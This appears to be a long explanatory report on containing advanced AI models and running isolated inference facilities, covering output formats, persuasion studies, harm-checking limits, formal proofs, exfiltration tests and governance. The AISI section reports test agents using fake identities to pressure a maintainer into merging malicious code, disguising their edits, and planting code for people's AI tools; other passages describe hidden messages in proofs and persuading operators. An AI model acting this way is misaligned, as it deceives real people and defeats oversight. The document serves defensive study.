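Suppose the law firm asks whether clause 14 of a new contract conflicts with an earlier one, and the model may only answer yes or no. The firm already knows what it will do in either case. A wrong answer can lead the firm to take the worse of those two actions, but not a third, so the firm can work out the worst outcome before it asks.

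A single yes-or-no answer may still lead to a terrible outcome, as when a general asks whether a radar signal is a real attack. Twenty such answers can pick out one of about a million possibilities, so a model that answers a long series of linked questions can end up designing something.

If the firm asks for a written opinion instead, the model can propose a course of action that none of the lawyers had considered. Such proposals are much of the value of a written opinion, but they also make it riskier. The lawyers can check the clauses the opinion mentions against the contract, but they have to read the whole contract to notice any it left out.

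A program can do more than other answers because the customer's computer runs whatever the model wrote. The program may handle data that the model never saw, and it may work properly for months before doing something harmful. It can also be very small, so a cap on outgoing data would hardly delay it.

An agent with internet access can act before anyone has read its output. Its messages also reach people who never asked the model anything.

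| Output | Who thinks of the action | Who carries it out | When somebody can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | The customer | The customer | Before acting |
| Text | The customer or the model | The customer | Before acting |
| Program | Mostly the model | The customer's computer | Before running it, if somebody can understand the code |
| Agent's actions online | The model | The model | Often only afterwards |

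An isolated facility could provide the first three without changing its network. The equipment at the boundary handles both a legal opinion and a program as short files.

### AISI's agents on the open internet

An agent can take unauthorised actions even when its sandbox holds. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute found 19 such actions in July 2026, in tests comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents solve security challenges. Seven models made 122 attempts, all inside virtual machines. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do.

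Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the conditions were unusual and one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. Another agent left accounts and materials online that later agents found and used.

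The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not notice the unusual traffic until 28 July. It then stopped all the runs within an hour.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports that the agents did not break out of their sandboxes. AISI saw no attempt to do so. The agents could already reach the internet from inside the sandboxes, so a stronger virtual machine would have made no difference.

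AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going outside its scope. Nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attacker). But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI cannot say how far the agents understood that the people were real. This matters for judging the model's aims, but the maintainer would have been at risk either way.

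AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being careful. It now plans to justify each decision to grant internet access, restrict which connections agents can make, and monitor runs as they happen. These measures are sensible, but an agent allowed to write to strangers can still deceive them.

### Early proposals for confined AI

Long before such agents existed, researchers looking for safer ways to use a powerful AI considered letting it only answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, called such a system an Oracle AI and examined several ways of controlling it. One was to return it to an earlier saved state after each small batch of questions, so that it could not pursue a plan across many conversations. Lampson's rule against memory between calls would have a similar effect. They conceded that even this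 narrow approach presents considerable challenges, and that an oracle might be safer than an AI free to act but would still be dangerous.

Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, wanted to restrict the questions as well. He considered a question safe only if people could eventually answer it without the AI. His example is a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each taking about three years to develop and test. The scientist thinks both are equally likely to work and asks the AI which to try first. The answer fits in one bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message.

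If exactly one of the two treatments works, a scientist who chose at random would lose three years half the time, so a reliable answer saves a year and a half on average. A malicious answer would lose the scientist at most the same three years as an unlucky choice. The benefit is unusually large for the risk, but only if the two treatments are equally safe to test. Yampolskiy suggested that a group of experts could review each question beforehand.

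He also wanted only simple, unintelligent programs to supervise and maintain the AI, and none of them would be able to release it. A simple program can't be persuaded, but it can still have exploitable flaws.

Yampolskiy wrote that nobody should ever let an AI out of its box, but in his essay *The AI containment problem* he calls long-term, secure confinement unlikely. He intended his protocol to delay harm while people looked for a permanent solution, and Thiergart argues for strong containment for the same reason.

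In 2016, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy warned that testing a powerful AI before release might itself be unsafe. The AI might tamper with the test environment, copy itself onto the internet or persuade its developers to do something dangerous. The three researchers surveyed the requirements for a safe container, the available mechanisms and their weaknesses. Their warning looks well judged after 2026, when agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all reached real systems or people during tests.

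The three followed this in 2017 with *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, on building sandbox software for intelligent programs. They wanted the software to protect against information leaks, cyberattacks from inside and social engineering, but claimed only a certain level of safety. Sandbox software is much better suited to the first two, because social engineering works through messages that the operator chooses to read.

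### How persuasive a model can be

For years, the best-known evidence on this was a role-playing exercise from 2002. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI in text conversations and persuaded some volunteers to release him, although they had expected to refuse. He did not publish the conversations, so nobody else could study how he did it.

Evidence on persuasion in general is now much better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on one of ten British policy issues. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. The researchers compared the results with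 those of a chat about a neutral subject. They did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves and spent about eight hours preparing.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the position, in points |
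|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13–14 |

In coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The coaching did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

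The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of people and models, the number of such claims predicted persuasive effect very well, whether or not the claims were true.

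Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost uncorrelated with the share of inaccurate claims. Checking would have been slow anyway, since 37 claims at two minutes each take over an hour.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the neutral chat, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations.

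None of this measures how often a model could persuade a trained operator to break a rule. The participants were online volunteers with little at stake, whereas an operator would know the messages came from an AI and might lose their job or go to prison for helping it. Moving someone's opinion on a policy by 13 points out of 100 is also much easier than persuading them to smuggle a copy of the weights out of the building.

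Still, the results give little reason to rely on an operator's resistance. Knowing more about an issue helped only slightly, as the AI's lead over human persuaders fell from 7.0 points among less informed participants to 5.4 among better informed ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. The experiments tested short conversations, but an operator might read a model's messages every day for years, and nobody yet knows whether the effects build up over that time.

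Even a short-term persuasive effect could be enough, because an operator who is persuaded once can do lasting damage. Anyone who reads the model's messages should therefore have no power over important decisions, such as approving a data transfer or changing the network. Somebody else can make those decisions from a fixed list of facts, without reading the model's arguments.

### Whether a program can check for harm

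An operator would avoid many of these problems if a program could inspect an output and reliably determine whether it would do harm. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no such program can exist in general. It calls a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever its program would harm people and lets it run otherwise. That strategy has to decide correctly, for any program and any input, whether running the program on that input will do harm.

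Their proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

Suppose a perfect harm checker existed. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I, isolated from the world, and then does something harmful if T stops. This new program does harm if and only if T stops, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every program and input, so a perfect harm checker is impossible.

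The proof in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* is correct, but it establishes much less than the title claims. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, traces the core of the argument to a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice showed that if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also uses Rice's theorem. The theorem rules out a test that works for every program, but an operator only has to judge the programs in one facility.

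The operator of a real facility can also reject any program it cannot show to be safe, whereas Alfonseca and colleagues require the control strategy to let every harmless program run. A checker that rejects everything never lets a harmful program through. A more useful checker accepts only programs of a simple, well-understood kind. It will always reject some harmless programs, which inconveniences customers but does not breach containment.

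Even difficult cases can sometimes be settled one at a time. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss busy beavers, tiny abstract machines that do as much work as possible before stopping. When they wrote, about 40 machines with only five internal states were still unresolved, and they took this as a sign of how hard it would be to analyse a superintelligence. In 2024, an online collaboration settled every five-state machine with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still undecidable, and no larger size has been fully settled.

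A facility can also make its programs easier to analyse, most simply by stopping each one after a fixed number of operations so that it cannot run for ever. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. They propose building AI systems from operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring that the systems always stop. No developer has built a leading language model this way, so for now the proposal suits small programs better than the model itself.

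Alfonseca and colleagues reject such restrictions because a superintelligence would have to work on problems like epidemics and climate change, with the state of the world as its input. This argument is about usefulness rather than computability. It raises the same trade-off again, since a restricted system may be safe enough but unable to do everything people want.

Also, not all containment depends on prediction. The proof assumes that the program has a command that harms people. But if a machine has no cable or radio link to a power station, its operator doesn't need to predict whether its program would attack one. The machine's answers are harder to deal with, mainly because nobody can write down a precise definition of harm for a checker to use. Alfonseca and colleagues expect that in practice people would have to accept a small rate of error.

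### Answers in a fixed format

The easiest way to restrict an answer is to let the customer list the possible answers beforehand. This works for sorting, ranking and choosing between options that are all acceptable.

An emergency agency might have five bridges to inspect after an earthquake and ask the model for the best order. There are 120 possible orders, so the answer needs about seven bits. Because the agency will inspect all five bridges whatever the answer, it can work out in advance that the worst result is engineers reaching the most dangerous bridge last. If that delay is unacceptable, the agency should close all the bridges before it asks.

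A fixed format such as a ranking also protects against persuasion, because it contains no arguments. Limiting message length alone protects much less. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to about 55 words per message, it was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater.

The format is hard to keep narrow. An inspector sent to an undamaged bridge will want to know why, and if the model is allowed to explain, the agency has to read free text again. Explanations can help people catch mistakes, so without them some mistakes may be missed. As a compromise, the model could choose from a list of standard reasons, such as the bridge's age or its distance from the epicentre, which an inspector can look up.

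This approach doesn't suit tasks where the customer wants something new. Nobody can list every possible legal argument or drug molecule in advance and check that each is acceptable. A format wide enough to describe any molecule could also describe a poison.

### Answers that come with a proof

For some tasks, a customer can check an answer without trusting its source. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take an enormous amount of computation, but the result can be checked quickly by multiplying them. A mathematical proof may also be very hard to find, but if it is written in a formal language, a short program can check each step, and people can examine that program thoroughly.

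Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed basing the control of advanced AI on this difference in *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI* (2023). People would specify what a system must do, and AI would produce both the system and a proof that it meets the specification. The proposal builds partly on proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that it follows the receiving computer's rules. The computer checks the proof and does not run the program if the check fails. Tegmark and Omohundro also imagine hardware that would run only code with a valid proof.

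Suppose a hospital wants a program that converts patient records to a new format. It could specify that every entry in the old record appears exactly once in the new one, and that the program changes no other files and opens no network connections. The model then supplies the program and a proof that it meets this specification. If the hospital's checker accepts the proof, the hospital does not have to trust the model or its explanation.

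The hospital still depends on its specification. If it forgot to forbid deleting the old records, a program that deletes them could still have a valid proof. The hospital also has to trust the checker and the computer that runs the program. A proof about software can't rule out a hardware fault.

Proofs and programs can also carry hidden messages, because there are usually many valid proofs of the same statement and many programs that meet the same specification. A model could use its choice among them to send out a key. Where the customer only wants to know whether a statement is true, the facility can run a proof checker inside and release one bit. A separate tool could rewrite programs in a standard form, which would remove some of the model's choices but not all.

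The approach works well for mathematics, encryption software, communication protocols and parts of chip designs, where engineers can say exactly what they want. It could also help the facility itself, which needs verified protocols between its partitions. It helps little with legal advice or medical diagnosis, because no formal specification captures what makes them good. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that provable safety is the only path to control therefore seems too strong for most of what customers now ask for, unless those services are also given up.

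### Review before use

For everything else, somebody has to check the answer before anyone acts on it. This works best when checking takes much less effort than doing the work, and when the customer can wait. A lawyer can quickly confirm that a cited court decision exists and supports the argument. A company can run a new program on an isolated machine with invented data. In one of the AISI cases, a member of the public who suspected that a file was malicious opened it in an isolated environment and came to no harm.

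The reviewer should be independent of both the model and the person who asked. Someone who has spent an hour discussing a plan with the model may already accept its assumptions. A fresh reviewer could receive only the finished plan and the original data, and write down what they expect to find before reading the model's reasons.

Other AI models can do some of this reviewing much faster than people, but they may share the first model's blind spots, especially if the same company trained both on similar data. A misaligned model might also hide instructions for the reviewing model in its answer, as AISI's agents tried to do with other people's coding tools. The reviewing model should not be able to act on what it reads, and its report should have a fixed format.

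Many customers will want to review only a sample of the answers, but a random sample can easily miss a few bad ones. If the model can predict which answers matter most, it may need to falsify only one. The customer should therefore review every answer that could do serious damage and sample the rest.

Review is weakest where the model knows much more than any available reviewer. An expert can test a surprising claim about chemistry in a laboratory, but may have no practical way to test a forecast of how another country will respond to sanctions. For such advice, the customer can ask several separately developed models, compare their answers with those of human experts and prefer reversible decisions. These precautions reduce the harm from bad advice, but they don't show whether the advice is right.

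Agents are hard to review because they may take hundreds of small steps that each look harmless. Asking a person to approve every step would make the agent very slow, and a tired reviewer would soon approve almost anything. A more practical approach is to let the agent work on copies inside the facility and have people review the finished result. An agent repairing a company's software could change and test a copy as often as needed, and the company's engineers would decide which changes to install. This wouldn't work for an agent that has to negotiate with a supplier or answer customers' emails, because each message takes effect as soon as somebody reads it.

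## Testing, certifying and running an isolated service

A customer who reviews every answer the model gives cannot tell whether a copy of the weights is leaving the building by another route. The owner of an isolated facility has to check this separately by staging thefts, hiring people to attack the facility, inspecting the hardware and proving that small, critical parts of the software are correct.

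### Staged thefts and attack exercises

In an exfiltration test, the owner replaces the weights with a worthless file of the same size, made of easily recognised data. Testers try to get as much of it out as they can, and a second team measures what arrives outside. Measuring outside is better than relying on the facility's logs, because a flaw that lets data out may also stop the logs from recording it.

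The owner can compare the test result with the design. With a cap of 1 megabit per second, testers who controlled every server for a whole day should be able to extract at most 10.8 gigabytes. If they extract more, either the cap has failed or data is leaving by another route. The test therefore has to include the management network and the storage devices that staff carry, as well as the customers' link.

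Attack exercises are broader, because the testers may also try to alter the weights, read customers' data or shut the service down. A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, which shows the owner what to repair. Somani (2026) argues in *Why Testing AI for Safety Is Necessary — But Still Not Enough* that testing AI systems reveals only what happened in the cases somebody tried. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, the owner can be 95% confident that the chance of success is below about one in 1,000. That figure applies only to attempts of the same kind, and an intelligence agency would look for a kind that the testers had not thought of.

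An SL5 operation with 1,000 people working for two years would also put in 2,000 person-years of work, compared with five for a team of twenty testers working for three months.

The owner can make up some of this difference by giving the testers a head start, such as the full plans and control of one partition. If they still cannot reach the weights, the result does not depend on the outer defences having held. OpenAI's tests in October 2026 did this with AI agents as the attackers, which can try many more approaches than a small human team.

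Some organisations are only beginning to run such exercises. VERITAS, a project led from the University of Illinois, is among the first to bring them to scientific computing, according to Help Net Security's *VERITAS project could change the way scientists secure AI* (2026). It will also pilot the new job of AI assurance engineer. These engineers will review unusual AI projects before they start, scan model files for malicious behaviour and check how much freedom agents have. The project has $896,000 for three years, about $300,000 a year, which would pay for very few specialists.

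### Inspection

Inspectors can check some kinds of isolation directly. They can open a data diode and confirm that it has a light source at only one end, or trace every cable that leaves the room. To check a shielded rack, they can put a transmitter inside and measure how much of the signal gets out. Inspection is much easier before builders close the walls and ceilings.

An inspection shows the facility's condition only on the day it takes place. A technician who replaces a pump a month later might leave a gap in the shielding or plug a cable into the wrong socket, so somebody has to check the affected area again after each repair.

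Customers may want an inspector who does not work for the owner. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, notes that outside evaluators of AI often have few resources and little insight into how developers build their models. It also describes methods for auditing a model without handing it over to the auditor. These would suit an isolated facility, where any additional visitor might try to steal the model.

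### What a mathematical proof covers

Testing can miss a flaw that a proof would rule out. The seL4 kernel, which Daughety and colleagues want to put underneath their guard, is the best-known example of software with such a proof. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009, when the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code. They wrote a mathematical specification of what each operation should do, then proved, with software checking every step, that the code never does anything else.

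This rules out whole classes of flaw, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, most security vulnerabilities come from memory errors of this sort. The seL4 team had found 16 defects by testing, and found another 144 while working on the proof. Later proofs showed that the kernel can stop programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission.

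All these proofs rest on assumptions, and attackers can look for ways to make them false.

| What the proofs assume or leave out | How this could matter in a data centre | What else the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| The processor and memory work as documented | A supplier has altered a chip, or an intruder has attached a device to the memory | Hardware tests and physical security |
| The code that starts the machine is correct | Somebody has changed the firmware | Attestation and checks of the firmware |
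| The permissions are the ones the owner wanted | An administrator has connected two partitions by mistake | Independent review of the settings |
| The proofs do not cover timing | A program sends a message by varying how busy the processor is | Separate machines |

The TEE.fail attack used a device attached to a server's memory to read the signals between chips. A proof about a kernel would not have prevented it, because the kernel could have worked as specified during the attack. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Kathleen Fisher of RAND and Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services treat assumptions, specifications and proofs as parts of a single argument.

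The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including developing new tools. If the effort grew only in proportion to the code, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years, and AI laboratories can have far more code. This is a strong practical reason for RAND's decision to use formal methods only on the most critical components of its facility.

### AI that writes proofs

AI may make verification much faster. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its agents had verified the core encryption code of Signal, a protocol that several messaging apps use. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that this took four weeks, whereas teams of experts usually need years. The agents wrote more than 6 million lines of proof. Researchers worked with AI models to write the specifications, and human experts reviewed each one. As a check, the team put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system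 proved both versions insecure.

Inc. Russia describes another AI tool that completed a verification project on the Signal protocol in half a day for under $500. A similar job had previously taken three specialists five months. The two projects may have proved quite different things, so their times are not directly comparable. Galois, a formal methods company, hopes to use funding from RAND to cut the work on critical infrastructure from person-years to person-days. It acknowledges in *High Voltage* that it still has to show this works at scale.

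Reducing the cost of a proof does not necessarily make it more useful. Inc. Russia quotes Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, as saying that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found further faults in the verified code. Wilson has a commercial interest in the comparison, but faults outside the specification are a well-known problem. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof, warn that developers may feel falsely secure if AI writes the specifications too. For a secure data centre, people should at least read and approve every specification, because a misaligned model could otherwise write one that permits behaviour the operator would forbid.

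### Proving which model answered

A customer may also want proof that an answer came from the approved model. Attestation provides this only if the chip and its signing keys are secure. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, replaces trust in the chip with a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular answer. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

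Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU capacity as ordinary inference, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Proving every answer would therefore take far too much computing for most services, but proving a random one in 100 would add only about 72% to the computing.

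The size of the proofs is a problem for an isolated facility. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, roughly 4,600 times the size of the text itself at about four bytes per token. Sending it over a link of 1 megabit per second would take two and a half minutes. A facility that strictly caps outgoing data would have to check most proofs inside and send out only the results, so the customer would have to trust the machine that does the checking.

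FlashProve also shows how a working system can differ from what has been proved about it. The method exists as a paper, a formal description in the proof language Lean, and running code. The team does not promise that all three match, so people still have to compare them by hand. No part of the program that generates the proofs has been formally verified, and a fault in it might reveal information about the weights. Even a perfect version would show only where an answer came from, not whether the operator had copied the weights.

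### Standards for certification

Certification requires a standard, and IAPS wrote that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. It argued that one would help governments set conditions for purchases and exports, and help companies demonstrate their security to insurers and customers.

Guo and Tomlinson's draft is a step towards a NIST standard, but it mainly analyses threats and recommends possible solutions. It covers only the computing environment, so a facility could follow all of it and still have weak walls or poorly vetted staff. NIST set a deadline of 25 September 2026 for comments on the draft. Organisations outside government can use the final version voluntarily. By law, NIST's standards and guidelines do not apply to national security systems unless the responsible officials approve. National security is the first use that RAND recommends for isolated inference.

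The Foundation for American Innovation explains in its gap analysis why ordinary standards do not transfer easily. They are written for defenders who can inspect traffic at the boundaries between networks. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators, at speeds that make such inspection impractical. The standards also include too little on checkpoints. Developers save these copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a failure, and anyone who steals one has a working copy of the model.

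The foundation studied training centres with a single owner. A facility that only runs finished models has no training checkpoints to protect, and its traffic should be more predictable. But it shares other weaknesses the analysis identifies, including powerful management systems, few hardware suppliers to choose from and inadequate rules on emissions. Until a dedicated standard exists, the foundation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and documenting where AI hardware needs different ones.

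RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) does this for a lower level of security, adapting 262 of NIST's controls to protect weights against organised criminals and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and organisations should be able to introduce them gradually within six to 12 months.

| Document | Attackers or threats | Status in 2026 |
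|---|---|---|
| NIST's SP 800-239 | Threats to the computing environment | Public draft for comment, July |
| RAND's SL3 standard | Organised criminals and insiders | Proposed standard, August |
| Task Force's SL5 standard | The most capable states | Version 0.1, March |

NIST (2026) held a workshop in July that included presentations on all three. Tomlinson also spoke about a wider framework for AI data centre standards, and a member of the SL5 project presented rules for secure work areas and protection against emissions. The SL3 standard seems the most useful for an ordinary commercial operator now. It would not be enough for a facility that claims to withstand foreign intelligence services, and version 0.1 of the SL5 draft is too incomplete to certify such a facility.

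### Isolated services for governments

Governments already use AI models on isolated networks. In May 2024, Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had installed a model based on GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a network with no internet connection. About 10,000 people could in theory use it. The model could read users' files but did not learn from them, so secrets from one file would not end up in its weights. The project took 18 months, and GPT-4 had been on the market for nearly 14 months when the service started.

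In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install o1 or another of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists from Los Alamos and two other US nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, were to share it. The plan included moving Venado to a classified network.

Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud that customers can run on their own premises, and in 2025 it made its Gemini models available on it. Google says the product can stay disconnected permanently, with no connection needed for administration. Because the model weights are then in a building Google does not control, Google uses NVIDIA's confidential computing to protect them.

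These services show that isolated inference is practical and that large developers will supply models for it. But the companies' public descriptions focus on keeping the customer's secrets off the internet. They contain little about limits on outgoing data, the age of the software or the results of any attack exercises, so outsiders cannot tell how well the services would protect the weights against a top-priority operation. A network with 10,000 possible users is also very different from the small, tightly restricted site that Comer and Young recommend.

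*Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for more isolated AI systems. Viggh and Tsagaratos work at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which does research for the US military. They point out that cloud providers can see everything their customers ask, and cite the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT. An air gap solves this problem. It does much less to prevent two others they mention, prompt injection and hidden biases in models, because staff can carry in a malicious document and a biased model remains biased on any network.

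### Running costs

Public figures for the cost of running such a facility are scarce, though a few simple assumptions show where the money would go.

Idle capacity is probably one of the largest costs. A commercial cloud can serve customers in different time zones with the same accelerators, but an isolated facility may serve a single government agency. If its staff use the model for 40 hours a week, the machines are idle for 76% of the time, and each useful hour costs about four times as much as it would at full use. The agency can reduce this waste by running long tasks overnight. This works for reports nobody needs until morning, but people who want quick answers need spare capacity during the day.

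Repairs become slower because every visitor needs an escort and every new part needs checking. If a facility has 1,000 accelerators and 5% fail each year, about one fails each week. The owner could install 50 extra accelerators at the start and replace the broken ones once a year, instead of letting a technician in for each failure. The owner may also have to destroy a failed disk rather than return it under warranty, because it could still contain secrets.

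A small facility costs almost as much to staff as a large one. Keeping two authorised people in a room at all times takes at least nine employees, whether the room contains 100 accelerators or 10,000. *The Model You Downloaded*, an essay on running one's own AI models, lists further work that a cloud provider would otherwise do, such as patching, security reviews and evaluation. An isolated operator needs specialists for this work too, and has to vet them.

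The model cannot search the live internet, so somebody has to supply it with current information. An incoming data diode can deliver news, laws or weather data every day without creating a way for the weights to leave. This is relatively cheap, but each delivery could contain text designed to manipulate the model. The customer also has to predict what the model will need. A law firm can send in every new court decision, but an analyst investigating an unexpected crisis may discover halfway through that an important document is missing.

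The model also becomes outdated. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 within three months. If a facility took six months to approve each new model, the model could be two versions behind by the time customers received it.

Old software is a more serious problem, because AI is making it easier to find flaws. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) warns that AI is shortening the time attackers need, although defenders can use the same systems. An attacker who knows which components a facility uses can spend years searching copies of them for flaws without touching the facility. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it believes supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Continuous updating is hard to reconcile with Comer and Young's rule against updates.

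Continuous updates would give attackers a regular way in, so an isolated facility probably needs to update less often. Engineers could prepare a complete new version of the software outside, test it for several months and replace everything at once, perhaps every year. They could keep a tested emergency procedure for fixing flaws that an attacker could reach through the incoming link, and fix the others at the next replacement. The owner would have to pay for a second set of machines for testing each version.

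### Who could require such facilities

Few companies would accept these costs without outside pressure or help. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven US systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then sets out four approaches for AI developers.

| Approach | Who has to comply | Main checks | Expected security | Burden on industry |
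|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | All developers of high-risk models | Government inspections and attack tests, audits, risk reports | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the US government | Outside audits, scans for flaws | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Outside audits, scans for flaws | Medium to low | Low |
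| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | No common requirement | Low | Low |

Only the government-enforced approach requires developers to undergo independent attack tests by the government. Under self-regulation, the government could offer these tests, but developers could decline them. Government tests matter for SL5 because a private auditor can hardly imitate a leading intelligence agency. The government-enforced approach would need a new law, and a regulator could fine a developer or suspend its operations. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could be a barrier to small firms and slow innovation.

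Authorisation for federal use seems the best match for an isolated inference service. The government would both set the rules and buy the service, and could pay the extra cost through its contracts. Other customers would not have to accept the delays. But this approach would not protect copies of the model that the developer keeps elsewhere, and a developer that found the conditions too strict could decline to sell to the government.

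The checks would also need to change. Regular scans for known flaws are useful when an operator can install a patch the next day, but a facility with fixed software would fail more scans every month, even if nobody could reach the flaws. An assessor would have to decide whether the isolation makes each flaw harmless, which takes much more skill than reading a scanner's report.

An industry scheme could start sooner because it would not need a law or new government purchasing rules. It could work for SL3, which protects companies against criminals they already have reason to fear. It is much less likely to produce SL5 facilities because, as Nevo argues, companies have too little incentive to build them.

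### Building before the need is certain

Supporters of early construction argue that a government that started only after somebody trained a dangerous model would be far too late. RAND's 2024 report suggested that the strongest measures could take five years to put in place, according to SecurityWeek. IAPS adds that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. Shielding and separate cable routes are examples.

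A facility that is ready early can also be useful in an emergency that may never occur. If it costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of preventing a particular loss, it is worth building when that loss would exceed $20 billion, though nobody can estimate that probability with much confidence. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* argues that superintelligent AI could justify spending far more on protection than would normally be worthwhile, which is reasonable if one takes the danger seriously. Mitch and colleagues also base the choice of approach on how severe policymakers think the risk is.

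Those who favour waiting can point out that the standards are unfinished and the best designs have not yet been built. Accelerators lose value quickly, and the next generation may have security features that current ones lack. A government that built a full-scale facility now might have to replace much of it before a model needed it. It could also rely too much on the facility and neglect the commercial data centres where most models would still run.

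A small pilot, like those Nevo proposes, is a good answer to most of these objections. It would show how often machines need repairs, how long customers are willing to wait and whether attackers can get a test file out, and it would cost much less than a full-scale facility. The government should probably pay for it, since the public would share the benefits. For a larger site, the owner could build the shielded rooms, power supply and one-way links first, and buy the accelerators as late as possible. The owner would still need time to test the site after installing them, so it would not be ready immediately if a dangerous model appeared.
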